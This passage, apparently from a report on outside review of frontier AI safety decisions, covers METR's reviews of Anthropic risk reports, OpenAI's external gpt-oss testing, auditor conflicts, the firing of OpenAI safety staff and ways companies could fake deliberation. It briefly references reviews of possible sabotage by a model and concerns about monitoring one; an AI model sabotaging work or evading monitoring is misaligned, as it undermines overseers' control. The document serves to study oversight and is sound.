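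Five of them had at first answered differently. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. When METR asked for details, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer.

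METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also points out that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they could still have given the same unanimous answer, and a 40% risk is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers were alarming. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Even so, double-checking only the alarming answers will tend to reduce their number. This is a small example of the pressure Karnofsky described, and outsiders know the details because METR could ask questions.

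METR again agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. Based on the Risk Report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey. Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* records that Anthropic updated the Risk Report on 26 May, eighteen days after METR published its review.

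### A review that changed a test

Neither of METR's 2026 reviews changed Anthropic's rating of the risk, and the model was already public by the time METR finished. A 2025 review of OpenAI's work had a more practical effect. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download and modify, OpenAI tried retraining it to see whether someone could get it to the High threshold for biology or cyberattacks. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results, since few of them had the resources to repeat the work.

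The assessors spent several weeks on this. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it changed the final test procedure because of their feedback. It also published a list of the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, internal critique, answers to questions | Its arguments, but not its rating |
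| METR on automated research | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Updated the report after the review; METR had expected a correction |
| Outside assessors on gpt-oss | Test outputs and details of the method | The test procedure |

The gpt-oss review gives the best evidence that outside criticism affected the work behind a decision, although that evidence comes from OpenAI. The published replies are especially useful because readers can check whether the company accepted only the suggestions that were easy to adopt.

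### Limits on outside reviewers

In all these cases, the company chose to give the reviewers access. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of either 2026 review. Anthropic used its editorial control once, when METR reworded a minor point in the March review that would have revealed too much about how Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never appeared. METR hopes to limit such editorial control to redactions in future.

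OpenAI's contracts are similar. Assessors need written approval before they publish, and the company treats results from unreleased models as confidential. It checks their drafts for factual accuracy as well as for secrets. The accuracy check may prevent mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute a finding before anyone else sees it.

Redactions have been less of a problem so far than one might expect. METR thought all five in the sabotage report were reasonable, though Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. In early 2026 METR also ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from any exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is useful because readers cannot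 otherwise tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or the weakest step in the argument.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but an assessor who wants more work still has a reason to be agreeable. The Illinois law makes developers hire their own auditors, much as companies hire accountants. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as a warning to careless auditors. But accounting fraud usually comes to light when the money runs out, whereas an AI auditor could approve poor work for years without a disaster exposing it.

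The field is also small. AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing, has raised money from an AI insurance company and from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. The insurer would benefit from accurate audits, and the employees may just want more accountability. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the group doesn't intend to become a regular auditor, which reduces the conflict of interest. Two people who wrote or advised on Singer and Ziosi's report have since joined AI companies, one Anthropic and the other OpenAI. Such moves don't discredit their work, but they show how hard it would be to find experts with no past or future ties to the companies they judge.

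Finally, a company's policy may rarely call for a review. Anthropic's RSP did not require METR's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not, and he thought it should at least do so next time. By then Anthropic had become less sure that the risk from automated research was low, so a second opinion would have been more useful than it was in February.

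### Questioning the people who decide

Most outside reviews concern documents. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing documents is no longer enough. Writing a good safety case used to require understanding the system, but companies now work faster, and an AI can generate a coherent argument that nobody at the company has thought through. Barrett and colleagues therefore want to test the decision-makers' understanding.

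A decision-maker would state in writing that they understand enough to make a particular decision. They would have to show this for the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, assessors would look for five abilities. With Anthropic's staff survey as the evidence, their questions might be:

- **Explain.** Why would the opinions of 16 employees show that the risk is low?
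- **Reason.** Would the argument still work if AI ran every experiment and people chose only the direction of the research?
- **Predict.** What result do you expect from the next outside test of this model?
- **Challenge.** Which step would you attack if you wanted to stop the release?
- **Revise.** Five people first gave a more alarming answer. Does that change your rating?

Decision-makers would also list what they do not understand and explain whether it matters. No executive can master every technical detail, so they may rely on experts if they can justify that trust. They would also have to identify the simplifications in the argument and say why each is true enough for the purpose. For example, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator of what models could do in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

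Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. One was a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The other was the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the robotics company's system and its safety argument. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish understanding from good recall.

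Staff could coach an executive to explain an argument, and probably to recite its weaknesses. It would be harder to rehearse a prediction about an unseen test or a response to new evidence. Even with better questions, the method is limited because a person can fully understand a danger and still accept it for commercial reasons.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers depend on employees who will answer their questions candidly, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff, which the press first reported on 1 October 2026, matters for judging its deliberation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

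OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

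The three gave a different account, reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruitment, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

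In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from the investigation. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company that holds dangerous models has to enforce its rules on confidential information. But the dismissals could discourage candour even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which answers to an evaluator are safe, and the easiest response is to say less. OpenAI had proposed only days earlier that a staff member write a dissent report on every frontier training run.

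OpenAI could reduce the damage without publishing private personnel details. It could write down what staff may tell outside evaluators and who can approve exceptions. It could also ask someone independent of the managers involved to examine the case and publish a conclusion. Outsiders can watch whether METR keeps its access and whether future evaluators report that employees still answer difficult questions.

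### Signs of deliberation and how to fake them

A sign of deliberation is useful if companies that deliberate show it much more often than companies that only produce paperwork. In a made-up example, suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, and that 90% of deliberating companies record an objection before a launch, while 60% of the others do so for show. Finding an objection then raises the probability that the company deliberates only from 50% to 60%.

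A change of plan in response to an objection is more revealing. Suppose companies that deliberate change their plans this way in 40% of decisions, and companies that only do the paperwork in 5%. If the probability that a company deliberates starts at 50%, one change raises it to 89%. One decision without a change lowers it only to 39%, because careful people often end up confirming the original plan. But if the company makes ten independent decisions and never changes anything, the probability falls to about 1%. Outsiders should therefore be slow to condemn a single decision and should pay more attention to a company's record over many releases.

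| Sign | How a company could fake it | How to make faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| Dated reasons | Write them after the decision and give them an earlier date | Give an outsider a copy on the day |
| Recorded objections | Ask a colleague to raise points that are easy to answer | Let the critic choose the subject, and publish the replies |
| Changed plans | Start with an exaggerated plan and cut it back to what leaders wanted all along | Compare the plan with earlier budgets and schedules |
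| Conditions set before results are known | Run the test privately first, then choose a pass mark the model will meet | Have an outsider hold the pass mark and a log of every test run |
| Admissions of weakness | Confess to trivial faults and leave out serious ones | Ask reviewers with full access what is missing |

A company can prove that a confidential document existed by a certain date by publishing its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can realistically work out the text from the string. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The company could still cheat by writing two memos, one for releasing a model and one against, publishing both hashes, and later revealing whichever memo looked better. To prevent this, it would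 have to publish the hash of exactly one document for each decision.

Recorded objections are more convincing when the answers to them are uncomfortable. OpenAI's admission about its GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards does not show that anyone argued for delay. A better record would include the strongest option the company rejected, the evidence that would have changed its mind, how much the objectors knew, and whether they raised their concerns while the decision was still open. Lerner and Tetlock's research suggests that this timing matters a great deal.

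Conditions set in advance are probably the hardest sign of deliberation to fake if someone outside the company holds a copy. Leaders can still overrule a failed test, but they cannot pretend that the model passed. If OpenAI had given an outside party its pass marks for GPT-6.1 Astra in advance, outsiders would not have to guess whether a rule led to the cancellation.
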